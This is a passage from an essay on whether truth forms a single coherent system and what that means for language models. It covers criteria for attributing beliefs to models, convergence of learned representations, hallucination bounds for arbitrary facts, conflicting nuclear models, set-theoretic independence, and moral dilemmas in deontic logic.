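GPT-4 could say that Tom Cruise's mother was Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. It is unclear whether such a model believes that she is his mother, and some philosophers think the answer depends partly on coherence. Donald Davidson argued that we can interpret someone as having beliefs only if those beliefs largely fit together. If a person said that it was raining, went out without a coat, denied that water was falling and saw no conflict in any of this, we would be unsure what they believed about the weather.

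Herrmann and Levinstein apply this idea to language models. They look for beliefs in a model's activations, because its behaviour consists almost entirely of text and nobody can reward it for honest answers by paying it. They propose that an internal representation resembles a belief to the extent that it meets four conditions:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about settled questions that the model should be able to answer.
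- **Coherence:** it roughly obeys logic and the rules of probability, applies to combinations of statements as well as single ones, and does not change when someone rephrases a statement.
- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way for different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on it in producing its output.

Coherence matters partly because true beliefs are supposed to explain a model's success, and partly because an observer needs to be able to say what the model takes the world to be like. If a probe finds that a model accepts "seven is larger than two" and rejects "two is smaller than seven", there is no good way to say what the model believes.

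None of the conditions is enough alone. A representation of what most Westerners believe, like many others, could be coherent without representing truth. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) adds that a model can avoid contradictions by committing to very little. It found that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 broke the rules less often than the 1-billion-parameter version, but only because the larger model abstained more.

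By these standards, the taxi networks had an accurate representation of location but not a coherent one. The experiments with altered Othello boards are evidence that the model used its representation of the board. Wolfram and Schein's results are evidence against coherence in GPT-4o, but they concern its answers, and its activations might be more coherent.

*Are language models rational?* asks whether incoherence is a fault in a model at all. The norms of rationality don't apply to a toaster, so it can't violate them. The paper grants that a base model may represent the world, but points out that not every representation is supposed to be true. For example, imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant is not a mistake, though falsely believing it would be.

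A base model is trained to predict text, so it would be working as intended if it used an inaccurate but simpler world model that gave the best predictions. It would also be working as intended if it contradicted itself when writing in the styles of Dragonevskiy's two authors. It could have a coherent model of what each author says without representing which of them is right. Its errors and contradictions become faults only when it is fine-tuned for truthfulness.

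Herrmann and Levinstein reject the quicker argument that a system trained only to predict text cannot have beliefs. They point out that evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans came to track the truth in many areas because doing so helped them reproduce. This does not refute *Are language models rational?*, which allows that a base model might track truth and denies only that the model is at fault when it doesn't. Both positions can be right, because Herrmann and Levinstein's point is about what a representation does, and the paper's is about what it is supposed to do.

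Amodei's optimism depends more on what a representation does than on what it ought to do. A model could use a coherent picture of the world to complete and correct its data even if nothing obliged it to have one. And a model trained to be truthful may have a duty to be coherent but fail to meet it, as Gemini and Haiku did on Potash's harder questions.

### Whether one world leads to one representation

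*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) offers a more ambitious reason to expect a unified picture. It proposes that different networks are converging on the same statistical model of reality, whether they learn from text, images or other data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. A photograph of a red ball and the words "a red ball" are two shadows of the same object, so networks that learn from either should come to represent it similarly.

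They also suggest why this should happen as models grow. Few representations are good for many tasks at once, so training on more tasks leaves fewer candidates. A larger network is also more likely to be able to form the best one.

Researchers tested the idea on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. A network's activations place each item at a point in a space with many dimensions, where similar items are usually close together. For each pair, the researchers found the ten pictures that a vision model placed nearest to the picture and the ten captions that a language model placed nearest to the caption, then counted how many belonged to the same pairs. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbours matched those of the vision models.

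In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some of the evidence for the hypothesis was an effect of network size. Activations with more dimensions look more alike by chance, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. The researchers estimated the effect of chance by shuffling the captions, then corrected for it.

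After the correction, one common measure of overall similarity correlated much less strongly with the language model's ability (0.45, down from 0.86). The correlation for the measure based on nearest neighbours stayed at about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which items they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast is hard to interpret.

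Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that the models agree closely even on neighbours. With 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbour may be the only other vehicle, so both models will pick it. With millions, the vision model may pick a car photographed from the same angle while the language model picks a caption about the same make. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the share of common neighbours fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. The share remained stable when they let the neighbourhood grow with the collection, to 1% of all items. So the models agree on broad categories, such as cars and birds, but arrange the members of each category differently.

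Others dispute that similarity between models' representations shows that they reflect reality. A network trained on photographs in which wolves nearly always stand in snow may have a representation that responds to wolves, to snow or to either. Philosophers call this ambiguity the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures of how representations vary together cannot solve it. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models' representations are alike but rejects the Platonic explanation. Huh and colleagues describe reality as a probability distribution over events, and a distribution is not a representation that models' representations could converge on.

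Similarity of this kind is also a poor measure of coherence. Two models might both place "Paris is the capital of France" and "Lyon is the capital of France" close together because they are about the same subject, which would not show which statement either model represents as true. Models that write out their assumptions can still differ a great deal. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, ten of Claude's eleven programs for open-ended situations included an element of chance, compared with one of eleven from GPT-5.6 Sol.

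Language models may agree with one another because they share training text. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* found that different models made very similar mistakes, including seemingly idiosyncratic errors on individual problems. If shared text explains their agreement, it is weak evidence of what the world is like, just as matching testimony is weak evidence when witnesses have copied from one another.

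## Factual truths that do not fit one system

Even a language model with a perfectly coherent picture of the world can infer a missing fact only if other facts bear on it. Philosophers who doubt that truth is systematic mostly take their examples from ethics, but factual truths also give reason to doubt this, for three unrelated reasons. First, no other truth implies a fact such as a stranger's birthday. Second, physicists describe the atomic nucleus with models that contradict one another. Third, the accepted axioms of mathematics leave some questions open.

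### Birthdays and the minimum error rate

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) distinguish arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday, from systematic ones, such as 572 < 120,523, which follow from a rule. They prove that a model that predicts text well must state plausible falsehoods (hallucinations) about arbitrary facts at a certain minimum rate, even if its training text contains no errors. There is no such minimum for systematic facts.

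Suppose a training text contains 100 statements of people's birthdays. Eighty are about a few celebrities who each come up several times, and the other 20 are about people who come up once. To estimate the chance that the next birthday statement from the same source will be about somebody new, we can take out one of the 100 statements at random and check whether the other 99 mention that person. In 20 cases out of 100 they don't, so the chance is about 20%. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

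Suppose users ask a model about birthdays in the same proportions as the source mentions them. About 20% of the questions will be about people missing from the training text. If the model always answers, it will have to guess these birthdays and will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Its overall error rate will be about 19.9%, even if it reproduces every birthday in that text correctly.

A model could avoid these errors by repeating only what it has read, or by declining to answer. The proof excludes both cases because it applies only to calibrated models. A model is calibrated, in Kalai and Vempala's sense, if the statements it produces with a given probability occur about that often, on average, in the kind of text it is learning to imitate. If 20% of the birthday statements in such text are about people the model has not read about, then about 20% of a calibrated model's birthday statements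 must be about such people too. Pre-training pushes models towards calibration, because a mismatch raises the training penalty.

Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *N* is the number of training examples, and *s* is the share of them whose question is answered only once in the text. *E* is the number of wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for birthdays, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. With 100 million examples, an *s* of 20% and perfect calibration, the minimum error rate is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or 18.0%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model would have an error rate of at most 20.1%, so the minimum is close to the best that such a model can achieve.

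The proofs depend on simplifying assumptions. In Kalai and Vempala's version, each document states at most one arbitrary fact, everything in the training text is true, and there are far more possible falsehoods than truths. The most important assumption is that, once the model has read its training text, every statement it has not seen is equally likely to be true. Kalai and colleagues similarly assume that the right answer to each question is random and independent of all the others.

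Better inference does not help with truths that are not systematic. If nothing else bears on a person's birthday, even the best possible reasoner can only give each day a probability of 1/365. Kalai and Vempala's theorem applies to any learning algorithm, however intelligent, but not where there are patterns to find. They exclude people who eat the same lunch in the same place every day, for example, because a model could learn their habits.

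More training text helps by supplying more birthdays, but in many kinds of data a roughly constant share of items appears exactly once, however large the collection grows. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that under similar assumptions, a model that produces statements absent from its training text will almost certainly produce falsehoods, whether or not it is calibrated.

### Declining to answer and looking things up

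A model that replies "I don't know" whenever it is asked for a birthday it has not read makes no errors, because that reply is not a false statement. Such a model is not calibrated, because people who write about birthdays rarely mention the ones they don't know. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that answers from a database and a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. A base model cannot easily behave like this, but post-training can teach a model to do so, which reduces its calibration somewhat.

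When a model declines to answer, the user still lacks the answer. *KGHaluBench* (2026) asked models to describe people, places and other subjects. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, were each right in 38.8% of cases, but Llama gave false answers in 30.0% of cases and Gemma in 58.7%. Nearly all of the difference came from Llama declining to answer more often. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-Mini were much more cautious and declined to answer about half the questions.

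Developers also have an incentive to make their models guess. On nine of the ten prominent tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, "I don't know" earns nothing, while a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. They propose telling a model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, and taking off nine points for each wrong answer. The same guess would then lose almost nine points on average.

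A model can also avoid the problem by looking the fact up, because it then only has to read the answer. This works only if somebody has recorded the fact where the model can find it. Kalai and colleagues point out that some questions have no available answer, regardless of the model's size or how well it searches or reasons.

Many scientific facts are neither as isolated as birthdays nor as predictable as sums. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, study statements that a model's training data make plausible without settling them. If the statements of this kind that a model proposes have an average probability γ of being true, then

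expected discoveries / expected falsehoods = γ / (1 − γ)

At a γ of 50%, the model makes one discovery for every falsehood, and at 10% it makes one for every nine falsehoods. The researchers trained models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and changes to DNA that would alter gene activity. They checked the proposals against results too recent for the models to have read. Models made more discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appeared only once.

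A model that never goes beyond its training text avoids falsehoods but cannot discover anything. This limit matters little for birthdays, where a guess is almost useless, but it matters a great deal for new materials, because a laboratory can test ten proposals and keep the one that works.

### A patchwork of sciences

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright thinks science is more like a patchwork of models, each of which fits a limited range of situations, than the traditional pyramid in which a few laws of physics support everything else. One of her examples, from Otto Neurath, is a banknote that the wind sweeps across a square in Vienna. Mechanics describes a falling cannonball very well, but physicists have no model that predicts where the banknote will land. Cartwright sees no good reason to assume that the laws of mechanics still govern the banknote's motion.

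In The Philosophers' Magazine's *How the Laws of Physics Still Lie*, an interviewer asks Cartwright why we should suppose that laws fail where we can't build a good model, if they hold wherever we can. Other critics add that a world with a few universal laws would produce the same patchwork, because most calculations from those laws are too hard to carry out. This seems a strong reply to Cartwright's claim about nature, but it doesn't count against her description of science.

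John Dupré, another philosopher of science, reached a similar conclusion from biology, arguing that there are many equally legitimate ways to sort living things, depending on the purpose. For instance, botanists long put onions and garlic in the lily family, but gardeners do not count them as lilies. Both classifications are based on real similarities, and neither is the only correct one.

Neurath's reasons for doubt were more practical. He led the Unity of Science movement of the 1930s, but he urged scientists to give up their belief in "the" system of science. *The Unity of Science* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007) describes his alternative as an encyclopedia, in which the sciences share a language and exchange tools without all following from physics. He thought people had to combine the sciences when they acted. For example, predicting and fighting a forest fire takes several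 sciences, even if nobody can derive one from another.

For a language model, it makes little difference whether the disunity lies in nature or only in what anyone can calculate. Even if the motions of atoms determine next year's price of bread, a model cannot calculate that price from physics. It has to learn economics from economic data, and facts about atoms will hardly ever reveal its economic mistakes.

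### Two models of the atomic nucleus

Disunity within a single science can be more troublesome, because its models may contradict one another. An atomic nucleus consists of protons and neutrons. In *The Atomic Nucleus*, Peierls (1959) wrote in *Scientific American* that different approaches to the nucleus suggested different pictures of it, including the liquid-drop model and the shell model.

The liquid-drop model treats the nucleus as a drop of fluid that nobody can compress. For a nucleus with *A* nucleons, of which *Z* are protons, it gives the energy needed to pull them all apart as roughly

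B = *a*₁*A* − *a*₂*A*^(2/3) − *a*₃*Z*²/*A*^(1/3) − *a*₄(*A* − 2*Z*)²/*A*

where physicists fit the constants *a*₁ to *a*₄ to measurements. The first term reflects the attraction between neighbouring nucleons. The second corrects for those at the surface, which have fewer neighbours, and the third for the electrical repulsion between protons. The fourth has nothing to do with liquids. It is a correction from quantum mechanics for unequal numbers of protons and neutrons, and physicists usually add another for odd numbers.

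The model explains nuclear fission well. When a heavy nucleus splits, its surface grows, which takes energy, but its protons move apart, which releases more. Yet every term in the formula changes smoothly as nucleons are added, so it cannot explain why one nucleus would be much more stable than its neighbours. But nuclei are unusually stable when they have 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 or 126 protons or neutrons. According to the FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Shell model*, treating the nucleus as a classical liquid with a few corrections cannot explain the stability of individual nuclei, or their spin and magnetism.

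The shell model explains these "magic numbers" by placing nucleons in shells, much like the electrons in an atom. A nucleus is especially stable when its shells are full. Lead-208, with 82 protons and 126 neutrons, has full shells of both. But the simple version of the model, which assumes fixed round shells, is of little use for describing how a nucleus stretches and breaks in two.

Taken literally, the two models cannot both be right. Molecules in a drop of liquid constantly collide with their neighbours, whereas each nucleon in the shell model travels almost undisturbed through the whole nucleus. Physicists use each model where it works. Inglis (1969) wrote in *Nuclear models* that such simplifications can be useful "in appropriate circumstances".

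The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science* describes the problem of inconsistent models. Anyone who takes a theory's success as a sign of its truth has to explain how two successful models can contradict each other if nature does not contradict itself.

The best explanation is that the liquid-drop and shell models both simplify the same object. A nucleus resembles a drop in its density and in how its energy depends on its size, and it resembles an atom in how its nucleons fill the available states. These resemblances are compatible, and the models conflict only if someone also takes the rest of each one literally. Similarly, the London Underground map and a street map show different distances between the same stations, though both describe one city.

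Physicists have also partly reconciled the models. Two identical nucleons cannot occupy the same state, and in a stable nucleus the low-energy states are already full, so most collisions cannot happen. This helps explain why densely packed nucleons can move so freely. In the late 1960s, Vilen Strutinsky improved predictions of fission by starting from the energy of a drop and adding a correction for the shells. Baranger (1973) wrote in *The present status of the nuclear shell model* that theorists still wondered why the shell model worked, and that many were trying to derive it from a more basic theory. Since then, physicists have calculated some properties of nuclei as heavy as lead-208 from the forces between nucleons.

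Queloz replies more generally that truths in science still fit together well within a discipline or a model, and Cartwright herself grants that there are "pockets of precise order". The cover of one of her books shows the sciences as separate balloons, all tied by strings to the same material world. Queloz thinks values have no such common world behind them.

The reply convincingly defends the view that truth is consistent, but it offers a learner less than Amodei's single web. A reasoner can infer a great deal within the shell model, but to apply a conclusion to fission, the reasoner must also know how far the model can be trusted. Neither model contains that information. It comes from experiments, a deeper theory or the experience of physicists, some of whom write it down.

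### A question the axioms leave open

Mathematics is the best case for systematic truth, because nearly all of its known theorems can be derived from the standard axioms of set theory. But the same axioms leave some questions open, the most famous being the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the sizes of infinite sets.

Two sets have the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. The whole numbers can be paired with the even numbers, 1 with 2, 2 with 4 and so on. But Georg Cantor proved that the whole numbers cannot be paired with the real numbers, which correspond to all the points on a line. Given any list of real numbers, he could construct one missing from it by making its first decimal digit differ from the first decimal digit of the first number, its second from the second of the second number, and so on. So there are more real numbers than whole numbers. In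 1878 Cantor proposed the continuum hypothesis, that no set of real numbers has a size between these two.

Nearly all modern mathematics can be derived from a list of axioms about sets called ZFC. In 1938 Kurt Gödel described a universe of sets that obeys these axioms and in which the continuum hypothesis is true. In 1963 Paul Cohen showed how to construct others in which it is false, by adding extra real numbers. So if the axioms are consistent, they neither prove nor refute the hypothesis.

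The situation is like knowing too little about Rescher's grid to tell which end of the middle row holds the x. But someone could find that out by looking at the grid, whereas there is no agreed way to look at the universe of sets.

Calculation could not count against the continuum hypothesis in the way it could against the Riemann hypothesis. If the Riemann hypothesis is false, a computer could in principle find a whole number that violates an equivalent inequality discovered by Lagarias.

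Mathematicians disagree about whether the continuum hypothesis has a definite truth value. Gödel thought it was either true or false and that new axioms might one day show which. On his view, there is a truth here that the accepted axioms do not imply. Others, such as Joel David Hamkins, think there are many equally legitimate universes of sets, so the question has no single answer. If they are right, a language model would be wrong to answer either "true" or "false".

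Adding the hypothesis or its negation to the axioms would settle this question but leave others open. Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that a program can list, and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, leaves some statements undecided. A learner that relied on deduction from a fixed list of axioms could therefore never have a complete account of mathematics, even with unlimited time.

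A language model could still accurately identify questions it cannot answer. For example, it can learn and explain the theorem that ZFC neither proves nor disproves the continuum hypothesis. But nobody can give a comparable proof that a stranger's birthday cannot be inferred.

### What each case costs a learner

If a developer tried to improve a model by searching its statements for contradictions, as several of the self-correction methods do, the search would go wrong in a different way in each case.

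| Subject | Result of the search | Cost to the learner | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's birthday | No contradiction, whatever date the model gives | It cannot fill the gap or notice an error | A record of the date, or declining to answer |
| The nucleus | A contradiction between two useful models | It may discard one of them, and with it fission or the magic numbers | Knowledge of where each model works |
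| The continuum hypothesis | No contradiction with either answer | It may adopt an answer that nothing supports | Reporting that the axioms leave it open, or an accepted new axiom |

A learner also has to recognise which kind of case it faces, and coherence alone does not always reveal this. If two dates for a duke's title conflict, at least one is wrong, but two conflicting pictures of the nucleus may both be worth keeping. Likewise, a model that assumed it could not work out any fact it had not read, as it cannot work out a stranger's birthday, would never have looked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

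## Whether truths about values form a system

Conflicting models of the nucleus at least describe the same object, but value pluralists think conflicting values have no such common object. In their view, when honesty and kindness require different actions, further inquiry need not show that one of them was a mistake or that they agree at some deeper level. Self-correction methods treat a conflict as a sign of error, so if pluralists are right, these methods could remove true claims about values.

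Queloz breaks pluralism down into four claims:

1. There are several distinct values, and nobody can reduce them to a single master value.
2. Some of them conflict, so people can fully realise one only at the expense of another.
3. Many of them are incommensurable, which means that they share no unit of measurement and no general rule of priority.
4. We should therefore not expect truths about values to fit together into one system.

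The best-known pluralist is Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas at Oxford. In his 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty", he attacked the old belief that all good things must ultimately be compatible. He later remarked that complete liberty for wolves means death for the lambs. Berlin thought that a perfect society, in which nothing of value is lost, was both unattainable and incoherent as an idea.

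In a 1979 essay, Thomas Nagel listed five sources of value: obligations to particular people, rights that everyone has, the general welfare, the worth of achievements such as discoveries and works of art, and commitment to one's own projects. According to *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas*, he argued that these sources cannot always be compared, so conflicts between them may have no resolution. Queloz quotes Nagel's later remark that evaluative beliefs are "not part of the attempt to describe a single world".

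David Wiggins and Bernard Williams argued similarly in 1978 that physicists can look for simple laws behind the appearances because there is a hidden level of reality for the laws to describe, but ethics has no hidden level. Queloz adds that our values come from many different traditions, and that it would be surprising if history had turned them into a tidy system. This argument is weaker, because mathematics also grew out of very different traditions and its theorems are still consistent with each other. History can explain why people's moral opinions are untidy without settling whether the truths about values are untidy too.

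The four claims are also less closely linked than the list makes them seem. Conflicts between several values would never go unresolved if one of them always had priority, and a single principle can conflict with itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* discusses an example from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. A guard at a Nazi camp makes a mother choose which of her two children he will kill, and says he will kill both if she refuses. The conflict comes from a single duty, to protect her child, which she has toward each of them.

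### Conflicts of belief and conflicts of duty

Williams, in *Problems of the Self*, describes two forms of moral conflict. In the first, a person ought to do each of two things but cannot do both. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, gives the example of Mary, who has promised to meet one friend at the airport at 7 p.m. and another at a distant gym at the same time. In the second, a single action has features that count for it and others that count against it. For example, telling a friend that his novel is bad would be honest but unkind.

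Williams thinks it is clearer to describe conflicts of the second form as if they had the first. In Greek legend, Agamemnon has to sacrifice his daughter before his fleet can sail to Troy, so it seems that he both ought and ought not to kill her. But his underlying duties are to further the expedition and to spare his daughter, and he could fulfil both if circumstances were different. Queloz goes further than Williams does in this essay and holds that some values, such as security and privacy, conflict by their nature.

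Moral conflicts differ from conflicts of belief in what happens when someone notices them. Suppose a man believes both that a certain person became a British minister in October 1964 and that this person is a Conservative. He then learns that no minister appointed that month was a Conservative. At least one of his beliefs will weaken immediately, because he sees that they are not both true. Once he decides which is false, he no longer holds it.

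Desires are different. A thirsty man who is comfortable in his chair does not become less thirsty or less comfortable when he learns that the drinks are in another room. Williams thinks duties are more like desires in this respect. When Mary notices the clash, she has no reason to doubt that she made both promises or that promises matter. If she goes to the airport, she may regret letting down the friend at the gym and try to make it up to him.

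Bernard Williams objected to theories that treat a moral conflict as a kind of confusion. Richard Hare, for example, held that someone who faces a conflict has to amend one of their principles. Williams replied that someone who did so could never face a conflict in the same situation again. But people often learn to avoid such situations, and this lesson makes sense only if both of the conflicting duties really apply in them.

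### The argument from regret

Some philosophers use feelings of guilt to argue that there are genuine moral dilemmas, in which a person does wrong whatever they do. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother, who depended on him. He would feel guilty either way, and his guilt would be appropriate. If guilt is appropriate only for people who have done wrong, he would do wrong whichever he chose.

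McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, objects that this argument assumes what it is meant to prove. Regret is appropriate whenever something good has been lost, even unavoidably, whereas remorse is appropriate only if the person has done wrong. Calling the student's feeling remorse therefore assumes that he did wrong, and if the feeling is regret, it is no evidence that he did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an army medic who must amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic. She will intensely regret the pain she causes, but she has done nothing wrong by saving his life.

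Mary's wish to make amends also does not prove that she acted wrongly. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) points out that someone who has done the right thing may still owe an apology.

Williams anticipated part of this objection. He wrote that distress at causing pain might have nothing to do with morality, but that regret at breaking a promise must involve a moral thought. That seems right, but the thought may be only that the promise still counted for something. Regret is therefore good evidence that a consideration still counts after somebody has acted against it, but poor evidence that they ought to have acted on it. Mary can have been right to go to the airport even though the friend at the gym had a claim on her.

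### Two jobs and a small pay rise

In a 2014 talk, the philosopher Ruth Chang illustrated incommensurability with a choice between becoming an investment banker and a graphic artist. If neither job seems better to you and the bank then offers an extra $500 a month, the banking job is better than it was, but not necessarily better than the artist's job.

If the two jobs had been exactly equal in value, the pay rise would have made the bank job better and settled the choice. If the rise does not settle it, the jobs were not equal, although neither was better. Chang calls such options "on a par". They are still comparable, and a person can choose between them for good reasons, but not by adding up points on a single scale.

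One objection is that the chooser may not know which job is better. If the artist's job is worth 53 points and the banking job 50, a rise worth one point does not change which is better, and someone who cannot estimate the scores accurately will stay undecided. Chang replies that the same thing happens in cases where ignorance is unlikely to be the explanation. A person who has just tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of tea may find that neither tastes better to them, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would not taste better than the coffee either. John Broome's explanation is that "better" is vague, like "bald", so in borderline cases there is no definite answer about whether one option is better.

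Even if Chang is right, no contradiction follows. "Neither job is better, and they are not equally good" is a consistent description, just as one suitcase can be longer than another but narrower. But incommensurability makes it harder to infer some truths about values from others. Ten jobs can be compared in 45 pairs. If a single scale ranks the jobs from best to worst, nine comparisons between neighbours in the ranking determine the other 36. Without such a scale, a person may have to consider all 45 separately.

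### From a conflict to a contradiction

"Honesty counts in favour of telling him" and "kindness counts against telling him" do not contradict each other. Both can be true, just as the wind can push a boat north while the current pushes it south. Queloz likewise describes moral conflicts in terms of what a person ought to do in light of one value and what they ought to do in light of another. His conclusion that such truths are inconsistent does not follow, because they could contradict each other only if they were about what the person ought to do all things considered.

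Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, makes it possible to see what else is needed. Let O*A* mean that Mary ought to go to the airport at 7 p.m., and O*B* that she ought to go to the gym at 7 p.m. Let ◇ mean "she can", ¬ "not" and ∧ "and". If neither promise overrides the other, her dilemma consists of three statements:

O*A*,  O*B*,  ¬◇(*A* ∧ *B*)

These do not contradict one another. Even "she ought to go" and "she ought not to go" do not strictly contradict each other, because the negation of the first is "it is not the case that she ought to go". Deriving a contradiction requires further principles. In the table, → means "if … then", and □ marks what must be true given how the world works.

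| Principle | In symbols | Williams's position |
|---|---|---|
| Agglomeration: if you ought to do each of two things, you ought to do both | (O*A* ∧ O*B*) → O(*A* ∧ *B*) | Rejects it |
| Ought implies can | O*A* → ◇*A* | Accepts it here |
| Inheritance: if you ought to do something, you ought to do whatever it necessarily involves | □(*A* → *B*) → (O*A* → O*B*) | Doubts it |
| No conflicting oughts: the same action is never both required and forbidden | O*A* → ¬O¬*A* | Can keep it if inheritance fails |

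The more famous derivation uses the first two principles:

1. Mary ought to go to the airport and ought to go to the gym. By agglomeration, she ought to do both.
2. She cannot do both. Since ought implies can, it is not the case that she ought to do both.

Williams rejects the first step. He points out that Tom may want to marry Susan and want to marry Joan without wanting to marry both. Similarly, Mary thinks she ought to keep each promise, but not that she ought to be in two places at once.

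This leaves a derivation from the other two principles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers harder to escape:

1. Going to the gym involves not going to the airport. Mary ought to go to the gym, so by inheritance she ought not to go to the airport.
2. But she ought to go to the airport. Since oughts never conflict, it is not the case that she ought not to go there.

Williams briefly considered a similar argument and found its inheritance step "less than compelling in purely logical terms". Inheritance can also be doubted for reasons unrelated to dilemmas. For example, a passer-by can help a robbery victim only if someone has robbed her, but if the passer-by ought to help her, it does not follow that someone ought to have robbed her.

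Rejecting agglomeration altogether is also a problem, because some reasonable conclusions depend on it. In an example that Beirlaen takes from the logician John Horty, the law requires Smith to fight in the army or perform alternative service. As a pacifist, Smith ought not to fight. We need agglomeration to combine these two duties and conclude that he should perform alternative service. Beirlaen proposes to keep the principle wherever a person can do both things. This lets us combine Smith's duties, since he can obey the law without fighting, but not Mary's, since she cannot fulfill both of hers.

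Even this restricted rule can lead to a moral version of Burley's trick. Suppose that Agamemnon ought to kill his daughter and also ought not to kill her. Then he ought to "kill her or burn his ships", since killing her is one way of doing that. He can also fulfil this duty without killing her, so the rule lets us combine it with his duty not to kill her. It follows that he ought to burn his ships, and the same argument works for almost any other action. Logicians call this "deontic explosion".

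Williams redescribes the case so that Agamemnon's duties are to further the expedition and to spare his daughter. The same reasoning then shows only that he ought to spare her and either further the expedition or burn his ships. To conclude that he ought to burn the ships, we would have to add that he cannot sail without killing her, and then apply the broad form of inheritance that Williams doubts. The narrower form is not enough, because it covers only what follows by logic.

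### Consistent rules that can conflict

The logician Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in 1980 that moral dilemmas do not make a moral code inconsistent. She defined a set of rules as consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. One of her examples is a card game in which two players each turn over a card. Black cards beat red ones, and high cards beat low ones. If the players turn over a red ace and a black two, these two rules conflict. But the deck may be shuffled so that no such pair comes up, and the players can then follow both rules throughout the game.

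The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this to defence lawyers, who must keep their clients' secrets but also tell the court if a client commits perjury. The two duties would never conflict in a world where clients did not lie under oath. But as the encyclopedia points out, this doesn't help a lawyer whose client has just lied under oath.

Marcus's definition is also easy to meet, since a code can satisfy it even if its rules conflict every day in the actual world. It applies to rules, whereas the derivations concern whether two particular oughts can both be true of Mary this evening. Someone who accepts all four principles must still deny that they can. Marcus does establish that a conflict is not enough reason to discard a rule. She thought that dilemmas give people a reason to arrange their lives and institutions so that their duties conflict less often. Mary could do this by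 keeping a diary, for example.

### Theories that allow no dilemmas

Utilitarians avoid dilemmas by measuring everything on one scale. On the usual version of their view, people ought to do whatever produces the most welfare, and honesty and kindness matter as ways of producing it. A good argument for using one scale is that people have to make trade-offs anyway. A hospital that pays for one treatment instead of another has in effect put a relative value on them, and if it values treatments inconsistently, it may save fewer lives than it could with the same money.

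The economist John Harsanyi gave the argument a mathematical form in 1955. Suppose that each person's preferences, and those of society as a whole, obey the standard axioms of rational choice under risk, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever everyone in it is. Then the value of an outcome to society must be a weighted sum of its value to each person:

W = *a*₁U₁ + *a*₂U₂ + … + *a*ₙUₙ

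But one of these axioms is that, of any two options, one is at least as good as the other. Someone who agrees with Chang about the banker and the artist rejects this axiom, so the theorem is no reason for them to accept a common scale.

Utilitarians can also explain regret, because people who feel bad about breaking promises will probably break fewer of them. Queloz doubts that this explanation is stable, because someone who came to believe that their regret was merely useful would find it hard to keep treating it as a response to a real loss.

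Kant allowed that the grounds of obligations can conflict, but not that obligations themselves can. This view is attractive because a person who asks what they ought to do wants an answer they can act on, and they cannot act on an answer that tells them to do two incompatible things. Defenders do not have to know the right answer in every case. McConnell compares a moral conflict to a question in history or physics where some evidence supports each of two competing hypotheses, and researchers who cannot tell which is right do not conclude that both are.

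*Moral conflict and its structure* (Brink, 1994) argues that if neither obligation is stronger, the person's only obligation is to fulfil one or the other, O(*A* ∨ *B*), where ∨ means "or". This seems right if a rescuer can save only one of two drowning people, since few would say that the rescuer does wrong by saving just one. It is less convincing for Sophie, because both of her options involve choosing a child for the guard to kill, which a parent seems forbidden to do.

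Williams replies that the word "ought" has two uses. Someone torn between two duties may ask a friend what they ought to do, and the friend may say, "You ought to do neither: you ought to go to the pictures". This is a possible answer, so the question cannot only be which duties apply. Choosing one duty means deciding to act on it, and the other can still apply. But this reply also brings Williams closer to Brink, because both can accept that a person deciding what to do chooses an action they can perform. Much of what remains in dispute is whether to call the consideration they don't act on an obligation or only a reason.

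### Interpretation and reflective equilibrium

Ronald Dworkin, a philosopher of law, defended the unity of value in *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011). The title alludes to Berlin's essay about foxes, who know many things, and hedgehogs, who know one big thing. Dworkin argues that we can understand each value only by drawing on other values, and that values support one another when we interpret them well. He does not reduce them all to a single value.

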